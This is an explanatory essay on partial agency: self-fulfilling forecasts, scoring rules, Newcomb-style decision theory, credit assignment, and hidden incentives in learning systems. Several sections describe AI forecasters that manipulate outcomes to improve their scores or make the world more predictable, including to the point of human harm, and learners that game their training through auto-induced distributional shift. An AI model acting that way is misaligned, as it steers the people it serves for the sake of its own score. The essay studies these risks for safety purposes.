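Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate. If the newspaper starts at 55% and keeps adjusting its forecast to the latest probability, the forecast drifts down to 10%. If it starts at 65%, the forecast drifts up to 90%. The first guess therefore determines whether the bank is likely to survive, even if nobody made that guess with the bank's survival in mind.

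The intern in Demski's story foresaw that something would have to select among such forecasts. One possible criterion is the score. An honest forecast of p has an expected Brier score of −p(1 − p), so 10% and 90% both score −0.09 and 60% scores −0.24. A forecaster who picks the best-scoring honest forecast will never pick 60% but is indifferent between 10% and 90%, although the difference matters a great deal to the depositors.

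Scoring rules other than the Brier score also create this preference for extremes. Under any strictly proper rule, either all the higher fixed points or all the lower ones score better than the one we start from. If the rule treats both outcomes alike, more extreme probabilities always score better. Some such rules favour one outcome. For example, under a rule that gives an honest forecaster an expected score of p², the newspaper's forecaster would prefer the run.

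A forecaster who doesn't have to be honest prefers the run even under the Brier score, but only because a failing bank is slightly easier to predict. If he announces that a run is certain, it happens 94.6% of the time and his expected score is −0.054. His best score on the calm side is about −0.078, which he gets by announcing a probability of roughly 3%.

Treutlein and Hudson worry about this mechanism in far more capable AI systems, because the most predictable worlds might be ones in which people are dead or under a machine's control. They regard forecasters that ignore the world channel as safer, partly because the choice among fixed points then depends on accidents such as the starting point rather than on a goal, though such accidents can also lead to terrible outcomes. They think the safest forecasters would predict only things they can't influence.

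Somebody could simply pick the best fixed point. An editor who knew about all three could print 10%, which would be true and would probably keep the bank open. Some algorithms do search for fixed points and let their designer set a standard for choosing among them, although the search can be very expensive. But this editor is using the world channel again. She has only replaced the forecaster's reason for preferring one outcome with a better one. (Objectives defined purely on a system's output leave the same choice open.)

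### When no forecast would come true

If the world responds smoothly to a forecast, at least one forecast will come true. If a decision depends on a threshold, there may be no such forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it.

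No forecast here matches the death rate that follows it. If the unit predicts 90%, the patients get extra care and 20% of them die. If it then predicts 20%, they don't get extra care and 90% die. A predictor that keeps adjusting to the latest record swings back and forth across the threshold. One that maximises its score through both channels settles on exactly 70%, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger extra care. Its Brier score is then −0.13, whereas any forecast that triggered the care would score below −0.41. The best-scoring forecast therefore leads to 90% of patients dying instead of 20%.

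The hospital could ask for two forecasts instead, one for each decision. "20% with extra care and 90% without" can be honest, because neither half depends on what the hospital decides. But the forecaster can still gain by lying. If she is honest, the hospital gives the care and she gets −0.16. If she says that 95% will die with extra care, the hospital withholds it, and she gets −0.09 for her accurate forecast of 90% without it. The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this for a single forecaster.

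Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and give each her own score minus the other's. For each action, the hospital believes the more favourable forecast. If both forecasters are honest, each gets zero whatever the hospital decides, so neither gains from steering it toward the more predictable treatment. Suppose the first forecaster claims that 95% of patients will die with extra care, while the second gives the true figure of 20%. The hospital gives the care, and the first forecaster scores −0.7225 on average and the second −0.16, so the first ends up with −0.5625.

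Each forecaster's two channels are her own score, which has a weight of +1, and her rival's, which has a weight of −1. If both are honest, a more predictable outcome improves both scores equally. These improvements cancel out and leave only the incentive to be accurate, so the competition has the same effect as a stop-gradient.

Hudson proves that only zero-sum competition can provide this incentive for honesty. In experiments in a simple artificial environment, training on the zero-sum score also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster and more thoroughly than removing the incentive to manipulate did. The main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters rarely do.

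### Beliefs that buy accuracy elsewhere

All these forecasters could announce forecasts they don't believe. The one who announces that a bank run is certain knows that its probability is 94.6%. Philosophers have asked the harder question of whether it could be rational to believe something false for the sake of accuracy.

The question arises in epistemic decision theory, which evaluates beliefs as decision theory evaluates actions, with accuracy as the goal. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves describes Emily, who sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse. If she is certain that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out.

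If she believes what she sees, she is right about the first child, but the best she can do for the other ten is to give each a 50% chance of coming out. Her squared error is then 0.25 for each of them, or 2.5 in total. If she manages to be certain that there is no child in front of her, her squared error is 1 for that belief and 0 for the other ten, so denying something obvious reduces her total error by more than half.

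Emily's trade seems irrational, even though it would make her beliefs more accurate overall. This is awkward for anyone who thinks the rules of rational belief exist to promote accuracy. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, Greaves's examples of knowingly false belief need several beliefs at once. The concert forecaster could gain by being wrong about a single event, but unlike Emily, he only had to announce his error and didn't have to believe it.

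Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein replied in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2019) by distinguishing between evaluating a state of belief and evaluating the act of getting into it. We judge an act by what it brings about, so taking a pill that stopped her believing in the child could be a good way for Emily to promote accuracy. But a belief has a different direction of fit. It should match the world as it is, so we judge it against that world and give it no credit for changing anything. By this standard Emily should believe in the child, because if the whereabouts of all eleven children are held fixed, denying the one in front of her can only make her less accurate.

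This reply gives the world channel a weight of 0 and offers a reason. One might object that it only redescribes the intuition, since a person who valued only accuracy wouldn't care whether the belief or the world had changed to make them match. The reply is more convincing because Emily needs her beliefs to guide her actions. She has to cross the lawn without tripping over the child, and ten accurate beliefs about the summerhouse don't help her do that.

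In another of Greaves's cases, Alice has an insecure boss who prefers to promote people who doubt themselves. If her confidence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. Only a confidence of 50% matches her chance, and it also gives the best Brier score, so the two ways of pursuing accuracy agree.

Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he'll make it. Any level of confidence will be correct once he has it, so direction of fit doesn't favour one over another. If he counts both channels, he gets the best expected Brier score by being certain, but certainty that he'll fall scores as well as certainty that he'll make it. Wanting to reach the other side gives him an excellent practical reason to be certain that he'll make it.

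## Does causal decision theory ignore a channel?

All the forecasters so far influenced the world by causing something to happen, as when readers saw a forecast and bought tickets, or children read Emily's mind and came outside. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should also take into account things that vary with its choice but aren't caused by it.

The standard test case for causal decision theory is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist who thought of it. A woman faces two boxes: a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already guessed what she will do, and he put the million in the opaque box only if he expected her to take that box alone. He is nearly always right, and she knows all this.

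| | He expected one box | He expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory rates an act by how well things probably stand, given that one does it. Causal decision theory rates it by what it would bring about. If u(a, s) is the payoff of act a in state s, and the act has no causal effect on the state, the two ratings are

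evidential: the sum over s of P(s given a) × u(a, s)

causal: the sum over s of P(s) × u(a, s)

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential rating of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and that of taking both is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Taking one box rates higher as long as his accuracy is above 50.05%. If she gives probability P to the million being there, the causal rating is $1,000,000P for taking one box and $1,000,000P + $1,000 for taking both, so taking both rates $1,000 higher whatever P is.

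### The link from policy to prediction

Let a be 1 if she takes both boxes and 0 if she takes one, and let b be 1 if the predictor put the million in. Her payoff is

f(a, b) = 1,000a + 1,000,000b

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows the agent so well that if she takes both boxes with probability θ, he fills the opaque box with probability 1 − θ. Raising θ then increases her expected winnings at a rate of $1,000 through her choice of boxes and reduces them at a rate of $1,000,000 through his prediction. If she gives the effect of his prediction a weight of w, the slope of her weighted winnings in θ is 1,000 − 1,000,000w. The weight is 1 in evidential decision theory and 0 in causal decision theory. She leaves the $1,000 if w is above one thousandth.

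This is why Demski, in *Partial Agency*, calls causal decision theory more partial than evidential decision theory, which accepts more channels of influence as legitimate.

*Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* describes the causal theorist's calculation as drawing a diagram of causes, setting the agent's act by hand and working out what follows. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's character causes both the prediction and the act. Setting the act by hand cuts the arrow from her character to the act, so the prediction doesn't change. A stop-gradient has the same effect in a neural network.

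### The causal theorist's answer

A causal theorist will say that there is no channel for her to ignore. The predictor either filled the opaque box yesterday or didn't, and nothing she does now will put a million dollars in or take it out. If a friend could see into the box from behind, he would want her to take both boxes whether he saw the money or not. Leaving the $1,000 would be evidence that the predictor filled the box, but it wouldn't cause him to have filled it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the analogy of a coin of unknown bias, where getting heads is evidence that the next toss will be heads too but doesn't influence it.

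People who take one box nevertheless end up richer. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who thinks one should take both, concedes that almost everyone who takes one leaves with $1,000,000 and most who take both leave with $1,000. The usual reply is that the people who got the million had a box that was already full, and would have had $1,001,000 if they had taken both. On this view the predictor pays people for being irrational, and this is so even if he is never wrong.

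The causal theorist also takes the prediction into account while she can still influence it. If she hears of the game before the predictor has examined her, she should become someone who takes one box, paying for training if necessary, because this would cause him to put the million in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she can hold that it is rational to cultivate the disposition and irrational to act on it afterwards, which is consistent even though it sounds strange.

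Medical cases strengthen the causal decision theorist's answer. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking is then evidence of having the gene, so evidential decision theory seems to advise against it, even though quitting would protect nobody from cancer. It would be odd to accuse someone who keeps smoking of ignoring a way to prevent cancer.

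Evidential theorists often reply that the smoker can feel her craving, which is already evidence that she has the gene, so lighting the cigarette gives her no further evidence. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that careful deliberation can break the correlation in Newcomb's problem too, after which both theories recommend the same choice. This may fail if the predictor knows more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent does.

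Calling causal decision theory "partial" isn't neutral, because the prediction counts as a channel only if the agent's choice affects it, and the two sides dispute whether it does. We could make the word neutral by calling anything that varies with her policy a channel, and by not assuming that she loses something when she leaves one unused. Both sides could then agree that causal decision theory gives the prediction a weight of 0. They would also have to agree that the contented smoker gives her genes a weight of 0, which nobody would mean as a criticism.

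The criticism that causal decision theory ignores a channel requires an account of influence that includes the prediction but excludes the gene. Logical decision theories try to supply one. As *Newcomb's Problem* explains, they tell an agent to decide as though it were choosing the output of its own decision algorithm, which determines both what it does and what the predictor expected. The output doesn't determine who has the gene. If this account is right, the causal theorist is missing something, but she need not accept that she controls the output the algorithm gave when the predictor ran it earlier.

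### Death in Damascus

The payoff in Newcomb's problem is one term for the act plus one for the prediction, with no interaction between them. An agent who ignores the prediction therefore still has a stable aim, which is to collect the extra $1,000. Learning that she is about to take both boxes gives her no reason to change her mind.

Causal decision theory has more trouble with Death in Damascus, an old story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early causal theorists, brought into the subject. *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) retells it. A man meets Death in the market at Damascus. Death is surprised to see him and mentions that they have an appointment tomorrow. Death wrote the place in his appointment book weeks ago, and the book is never wrong. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival scores 100 and dying scores 0.

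| | Damascus is in the book | Aleppo is in the book |
|---|---|---|
| He stays in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| He flees to Aleppo | 100 | 0 |

The outcome depends only on whether his act matches the prediction. Suppose Death's surprise leaves him 80% sure that the book has him in Aleppo. Causal decision theory then rates staying at 80 and fleeing at 20, so he decides to stay. But now he knows that he will be in Damascus tomorrow, so Damascus is almost certainly in the book, and he had better flee. Once he decides to flee, by the same reasoning he had better stay. Evidential decision theory rates both cities at 0, so by that theory it doesn't matter where he goes.

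Solomon's preferred remedy is to let the man keep deliberating. He becomes slightly more confident that he will do whatever looks better, revises his beliefs about the book accordingly, and rates the options again. He stops when this no longer changes anything, which happens when he is 50% confident that he will choose each city. Both options then have a rating of 50, so he is indifferent, as the evidential theorist is.

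But 50 is a strange rating for a man to give a city when he is sure to die wherever he goes. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, showed the difference by adding a coin to the case. If the man lets a coin toss decide where he goes, Death can't have foreseen the result, so the man has an even chance of living. An evidential agent rates the coin at 50 and each city at 0, and would pay for the coin. Solomon's deliberator rates all three at 50 and wouldn't pay anything. Solomon defends this by arguing that going to Aleppo is either certainly fatal or certainly safe, and the coin only replaces these with their average. I doubt this would persuade the man, since he also believes that nobody who picks a city for himself survives.

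### Buying empty boxes

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses the same structure to take a causal agent's money. A seller offers him two closed boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both believe that she predicts correctly 75% of the time, and he has no way to randomise that she can't foresee.

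Any box he buys holds money only if she was wrong, so on average he gets

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An evidential agent therefore keeps his dollar. A causal agent estimates how likely each box is to hold money, without treating his own purchase as evidence. Let P₀, P₁ and P₂ be his probabilities that the predictor expected him to buy nothing, box 1 and box 2, respectively.

- Box 1 holds money with probability P₀ + P₂.
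- Box 2 holds money with probability P₀ + P₁.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums add up to 1 + P₀, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. He therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from the better box. He buys it but loses $0.25 on average, and as soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

The reply that the game pays people for being irrational is less convincing here, because the causal agent voluntarily hands over money he could have kept by walking away. In Newcomb's problem he at least leaves with $1,000.

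Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a version in which the buyer is certain to lose money, rather than losing only on average. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her 20 cents. On Monday he judges his Tuesday purchase as he would anybody else's, so he expects it to lose 25 cents and pays the 20. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Like the earlier money pump, this takes money from an agent who can see every step in advance. An evidential agent would also pay on Monday if he knew that he would be using causal decision theory on Tuesday.

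### Can the buyer keep his money?

Being less predictable would protect the buyer only if he were completely unpredictable, because the seller can adjust the prize to suit any accuracy above 50%. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still values the better box at 5 cents or more above its price, and he loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost, so people are fairly easy to predict even when they are trying not to be. If the buyer is a computer program, a seller who has a copy of it can predict its choices perfectly, as long as it doesn't use outside randomness.

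If he had a coin whose flips the seller couldn't predict, he could let it pick the box and make 50 cents on average. But ordinary causal decision theory gives him no reason to prefer this, since a random choice between two boxes is never better than the box he rates higher. The seller can also watch for the coin and empty both boxes if the buyer takes it out.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects to how the buyer forms his beliefs. Schwarz thinks a choice must still look best once the agent knows he is about to make it. Philosophers call such a choice ratifiable. The definition is the same as that of a performatively stable forecast, with an act in place of the forecast. None of the buyer's options is ratifiable, because if he is about to buy box 1, box 2 looks better, and if he is about to buy nothing, both boxes look full.

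Schwarz concludes that the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and does better than the evidential agent. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, but he also has some sympathy for the view that rationality then doesn't settle what to do. In that case, paying 20 cents on Monday may be a sensible precaution against acting stupidly on Tuesday. This is a good defence against the charge that causal decision theory recommends the purchase, but it leaves a predictable buyer without advice.

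Another possibility is to make the buyer cautious. Solomon defends causal agents in a similar game by letting them give less weight to the chance of a good outcome, for instance by squaring its probability. An even chance of $3 then counts as 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so the buyer keeps his dollar. But if he becomes sure that he will keep it, he must think that each box has at least a 75% chance of being full. Squaring this gives about 0.56, so a box is worth about $1.69 to him and he wants to buy again. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a buyer who considers several sets of probabilities and rates each box by the worst of them. He would buy nothing here and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

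To defend the Monday payment, causal theorists can appeal to a view they commonly hold, that we should judge a series of choices one at a time because nobody can make them all at once. They can also point out that their theory gives different advice before and after Newcomb's predictor makes his prediction, because the agent can influence it only beforehand. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the buyer's influence doesn't change in this way between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The buyer could instead follow on Tuesday the plan he would have committed to on Monday. He would then refuse to pay the 20 cents, but he would still buy a box and lose 25 cents on average.

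### What an agent gives up by looking

Evidential decision theory can ignore the same channel once an agent has seen what the boxes contain. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and she can see the million dollars. Taking one box would no longer tell her anything about the contents, so evidential decision theory recommends taking both. Before she looked, it would have recommended paying for a way to bind herself to taking one.

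Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov posted in 2009, isolates the effect of observing the coin's outcome. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would pay on tails. The coin has landed tails, and he is asking for the money.

Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

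0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Once you have seen tails, paying costs $100 and gets you nothing. Let θ be your probability of paying on tails. Raising θ from 0 to 1 adds $10,000 to your winnings on heads and takes $100 from your winnings on tails. An agent that updates in the ordinary way gives the heads case a weight of 0 after seeing tails, so it refuses to pay. An updateless agent pays because it keeps following the policy that looked best before it saw anything. Demski counts ordinary updating as partial agency because it ignores θ's effect on the heads case.

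The updating agent can reply that the coin has already landed. The $10,000 was available only if it had landed the other way, and paying now can't change that. An evidential theorist who refuses to pay for this reason is using much the same argument that the causal theorist used about the opaque box, so it would be inconsistent to call only one of them partial.

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which this costs the evidential theorist money. A player sees a coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who hasn't seen the coin but has predicted the player's strategy, then guesses how it landed. When the coin lands heads, "Up" is the obvious announcement, earning the player 40 if the demon guesses heads and 400 if he guesses tails.

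| Strategy | Average on heads | Average on tails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Up" on both | 220 | 34 | 127 |
| "Up" on heads, "Down" on tails | 40 | 44 | 42 |

If a player always announces "Up", her announcement reveals nothing about the coin, so the demon has to guess at random. But if the coin lands tails, an evidential agent compares 44 for "Down" with 34 for "Up" and announces "Down". She gains 10 on tails but loses 180 on heads, because the demon now knows that "Up" means heads. At least one version of causal decision theory, Dmitri Gallow's, announces "Up" on tails and earns the 127.

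Weatherson doesn't count this as a victory for Gallow's theory, because an agent following it would still announce "Up" if the 400 were only 50, and would then average 39.5, less than the evidential agent's 42. Which agent does better on average depends on a number that neither considers after tails. He concludes that evidential theorists can't coherently use their larger winnings in Newcomb's problem as an argument. An updateless agent would consider that number and announce "Up" on tails only if the number were above 60. Weatherson doesn't aim his argument at updateless theories, although he thinks there are other reasons to reject them.

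### Uncertainty about mathematics

We might try to define full agency as choosing the best policy before learning anything. This is clear enough for a coin flip, where the agent lists the ways the coin could land, gives each a probability and calculates what each policy would earn on average.

Suppose the predictor uses a digit of pi instead. He asks for $100 if the trillionth decimal digit is odd, and if it is even he pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid had it been odd. Nobody can tell which it is just from the definition of pi, so before calculating it you might reasonably give each answer 50%. Theorists call this logical uncertainty, because the answer already follows from things you know. The policy of paying still seems to be worth $4,950 on average.

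Then you do the calculation, and the digit is odd. To go on valuing the policy as before, you have to consider what would have happened if the digit had been even. Unlike a coin landing the other way, a different value for that digit of pi would be a contradiction. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, including that the predictor would have paid you and that he wouldn't. Logical decision theories have the same difficulty, because a fixed algorithm with a fixed input has only one output, and supposing that it gave another means supposing something mathematically false.

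It is also unclear how much mathematics an updateless agent should set aside. If it chose its policy before learning any, it couldn't work out that half of $10,000 minus half of $100 is $4,950. It has to do some calculations first, and wherever it stops, a predictor could have based his offer on one of the results it has already accepted. Demski concludes that we know how to describe strategies that update to different degrees, but not one that doesn't update at all.

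This complicates his suggestion that full agents need partial agency for their beliefs. When a commenter pressed him, he noticed that a fully updateless agent never updates, so it might not need partial agency. He then made a weaker claim, that fuller agents often want to use more partial methods for some of their internal processes. Arithmetic is a good example, since an agent that let its preferences influence its sums couldn't tell which policy was best.

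## Does training produce partial agents by default?

Demski asked why partial agents are so common when selection favours whatever scores best. His tentative answer, in *Partial Agency*, is that "partial agency is what selection processes incentivize by default". A learner improves by doing much the same thing repeatedly and getting feedback each time, so its training tends to miss any benefit that shows up on a later attempt.

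### Free riders

Suppose a translation program keeps learning from its users' corrections. If it mistranslates a long sentence on Monday, the user writes a shorter one on Tuesday. The program loses 1 point for the mistranslation, but scores 5 points more on the short sentence than it would have on another long one. A program that maximised its total score over both days would mistranslate the first sentence and end up 4 points ahead.

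Demski argues that a neural network learning from one sentence at a time has little reason to discover this trick:

1. Some part of the network botches Monday's sentence. The error goes up, so training weakens that part.
2. Tuesday's sentence is short and the network translates it well. Training strengthens the parts that translated it.
3. The part that botched Monday's sentence gets no credit for Tuesday, because it only made the sentence easy and didn't translate it.
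4. The other parts gained from the trick without paying for it. They keep growing until the network translates long sentences properly, and the user goes back to writing them.

Let a be Monday's answer and b Tuesday's. Monday's error is L₁(a). Tuesday's error is L₂(b, a), since Monday's answer affects what the user writes. The slope of the total error in a is

∂L₁/∂a + ∂L₂/∂a

but training uses only the first term. The software finds slopes by working backward through the network's own calculations, and the user's decision to write a shorter sentence isn't one of them. The network therefore has a stop-gradient that nobody installed.

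The trick could survive if the part that botches long sentences also translates short ones, because Tuesday's success would then strengthen that part. Demski thinks this is fragile. If ten parts can translate short sentences equally well, each gets roughly a tenth of the credit, or 0.5 points, so the botching part still loses 0.5 points overall.

### Does the argument need independent data?

In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah traced partial agency to an assumption behind most learning algorithms that data points are independent draws from a fixed source. Algorithms built on this assumption can't represent one data point's effect on another. In supervised learning, where a system learns from questions with known answers, each question is a data point, so the algorithm misses any effect of today's answer on tomorrow's question. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards,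 a data point is usually a whole episode, such as one game, so the algorithm misses effects on later games, including changes in how the opponent plays.

Demski agreed at first, then decided that independence was irrelevant. His counterexample was Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the entire history of the data. It starts by giving shorter programs more weight. After each observation, it multiplies every program's weight by the probability the program gave that observation, then rescales the weights. This procedure does not require the data points to be independent.

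In an example with only two hypotheses, M and F have equal weight. M gives slightly worse answers on odd days, and people's reactions to those answers make even days easier to predict. M and F assign the following probabilities to what actually happens.

| | Odd days | Even days |
|---|---|---|
| M, which manipulates | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| F, which doesn't | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Without the manipulation, both would give 0.5 every day, and each one's weight would be multiplied by 0.25 over two days. With it, M's weight is multiplied by 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and F's by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. M has improved its own record, but it has improved F's more. After 20 days, M's share of the weight has fallen from 50% to less than 10%, and eventually it is too small for M's answers to influence anybody.

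Shah replied that he had called independence a frequent cause of partial agency, not the only one. Demski's example does show that a learner can take the whole history into account without favouring hypotheses that improve it. Updating depends only on how well each hypothesis predicted, not on which one was shaping the forecasts that people heard.

### Evolving to extinction

M loses because its manipulation helps F as well. A hypothesis that makes things harder for its rivals has better prospects.

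Biology has the same problem. A gene might make its carriers release a poisonous gas and also protect them slightly from it. Everyone would be worse off, but the carriers would suffer less than the rest, so the gene would spread, possibly until the species died out. Demski argued in a later post in the *Partial Agency* sequence that a system of competing hypotheses can go wrong in the same way.

He imagined a prediction system that keeps diagnostic logs for people to read, in which each hypothesis can write whatever it likes. Suppose that a hypothesis with a weight of 0.1 prints a stock tip, and its readers respond by doing something surprising. The hypothesis had given this event a probability of 0.9 and all the others had given it 0.1. The system as a whole had therefore given it

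0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The hypothesis contributed half of that 0.18, so its weight rises to 0.5. The system's log loss, which is the negative of its logarithmic score, is −ln 0.18, or about 1.71.

The hypothesis could have used its influence to bring about an event that every hypothesis gave a probability of 0.99. The system's loss would then have been only 0.01. But the helpful hypothesis's weight would have stayed at 0.1, because all the hypotheses would have predicted the event equally well.

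If the hypothesis repeats its trick with similar events, its weight and the system's loss change as follows.

| Round | Weight before | Probability the system gave | System's loss | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

By the third round, the system predicts the trick fairly well, so a smaller hypothesis can now gain by causing something that the dominant one doesn't predict. Demski concluded that such a system would eventually favour hypotheses that make events as hard as possible for the system to predict, provided that at least one hypothesis can predict them.

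The arsonist in the prediction market made money in much the same way. The hospital's two forecasters also competed, but both knew the true probabilities, so neither could surprise the other.

One reader was confused by the description of hypotheses as wanting things and printing messages, because in probability theory a hypothesis is just an event and can't do anything. Demski answered that in a real system each hypothesis could be a piece of running code, and that by "want" he meant only that code which behaves this way gains weight. Hubinger pointed out that this might happen without any planning. If the system has to predict its own logs, a hypothesis that fills them with random text and predicts that text correctly gains weight relative to all the others.

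Another reader attributed the problem to the logs. Demski replied that hypotheses can influence events without logs, as long as people act on the system's forecasts. He was less sure that the argument applies to neural networks, because training adjusts a single network and doesn't keep a set of competing hypotheses. Parts of a large network might compete in a similar way, but he called the parallel imperfect.

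### Learning to act

All these learners make predictions, which are unusually easy to correct. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, she knows that a higher number would have been better, and she can calculate the score any other forecast would have received.

Knowing that a company made $100,000 last quarter doesn't help much in deciding whether to give its chief executive a bonus. The profit may have come from something he did two years ago, and nobody can observe what the company would have earned if he had acted differently. *The Credit Assignment Problem* defines credit assignment as turning feedback like this into improvements in strategy.

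In the 1970s the computer scientist John Holland tried to solve the credit assignment problem with a kind of economy. His programs consisted of many small procedures. A procedure that produced a good result received a payment and passed some of it back to the procedure that had activated it, which did the same. Some procedures became parasites, collecting payments by activating useful procedures without contributing anything themselves. Backpropagation, the backward calculation of slopes, later solved the problem inside neural networks, but it can't calculate how much an action contributed to what happened in the world.

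If the company could replay the quarter a thousand times under different executives, it could compare the totals. Programs that learn to play video games do roughly this. A learner that gets only one run can instead train a second component, called a critic, to predict the total reward still to come. If the critic's estimate rises from 50 to 60 after an action, training strengthens that action. Another option, called policy gradient, credits every action with all the reward that follows it. The chief executive then gets paid for good luck too, but luck averages out over enough quarters. Demski suspects that this works only for a learner that keeps returning to similar situations.

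Any of these methods can teach the translation program to botch sentences if Monday and Tuesday belong to the same episode. Episodes with a botched sentence then score 4 points more than episodes without one, so training strengthens whatever the program did in them. That still includes behaviour that didn't help raise the score, but it also includes the botching that did.

Language models now learn to act from such rewards, often with crude credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the problem. Some standard methods give the same credit to every token, or fragment of text, in an attempt. A model acting as an agent may take more than 100 turns on a task. If a wrong step on turn 3 makes the attempt fail, these methods give dozens of correct later steps the same penalty as the wrong one.

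Zhang proves that a record of what an agent saw, what it did and the rewards it received may not show even whether an action helped or hurt, however long the record is. Suppose a doctor gives a drug only to patients with a certain symptom, which she leaves out of her notes, and all her patients recover. Her notes would be the same whether the drug saved the patients who got it or did nothing for them and would have killed the others.

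### The conjecture about full agency

The critic in actor-critic learning led Demski to suggest that learning to act might always require two levels, one that learns to predict and one that learns to act on those predictions. The predictions have to stay independent of the agent's goals, since a critic rewarded for favourable evaluations would learn to give them whether or not the agent was doing well. Demski found this arrangement natural for a partial agent but suspicious for a full one, because it gives the agent two objectives, accuracy and reward.

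He conjectured that no learning system leads to full agency, in the sense of eventually learning to take every Pareto improvement. He argued that learning to act always requires a model, and that having a model always leads to some form of myopia. He described this as "all pretty out there" and didn't claim much confidence in it. *Partial Agency* had explicitly declined to make this conjecture. It left open, for instance, whether a learner could approach full agency by giving the future more and more weight.

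Demski also mentions reasons to doubt the conjecture. Self-modifying agents tend to become more consistent, which might turn a learner that got close to full agency into a full agent. Evolution is an exception to the first premise, because it improves how organisms act by using their actual reproductive success as feedback, without predicting anything. But an animal can't learn from this feedback during its own life, and evolution seems to be myopic in other ways.

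### Evolution inside a computer

A commenter called Ofer thought evolutionary algorithms might defeat the free-rider argument too. These algorithms keep a population of models, copy the ones that score well, make random changes and repeat. Suppose one parameter setting makes a model do something today that makes tomorrow's questions easier. Ordinary training never strengthens this setting, but an evolutionary algorithm will copy the models that have it if they score better tomorrow.

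Demski asked why those models would score better than the others. If the whole population answers the same questions, every model benefits from the easier ones. Ofer agreed that his reasoning was wrong and added a retraction to his comments.

His argument works if each model has its own questions, because a model that makes tomorrow's questions easier then keeps the benefit. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested learners in this situation in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data that the learner itself causes. They call an incentive to cause such a change "hidden" if the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and "revealed" if the learner would learn to act on it.

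In one test, the learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move and receives the following rewards.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 1/2 and lowers the next round's by 1. A learner that always defects gets −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. If the next round's reward has weight w, cooperating is better when w is above 1/2. The researchers set w to 0, so a learner that does what they intended will defect.

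In a second test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so its best guess for each is 0. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes all uncertainty about the other number in the next round.

Learners with ordinary training passed both tests, almost never sacrificing the present round for the next. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning algorithms. It trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, randomly varying the copies' settings, such as how fast they learn. The reward stayed the same, but many learners now sacrificed the present round for the next. Larger populations and more frequent copying made this more common.

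The effect appeared even when the researchers copied learners after every round, judging each by that round's reward alone, which might seem too soon for patience to be rewarded. They suggest this happens because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too. Habitual cooperators therefore tend to get a reward of 0 and habitual defectors −1/2, so the algorithm copies the cooperators.

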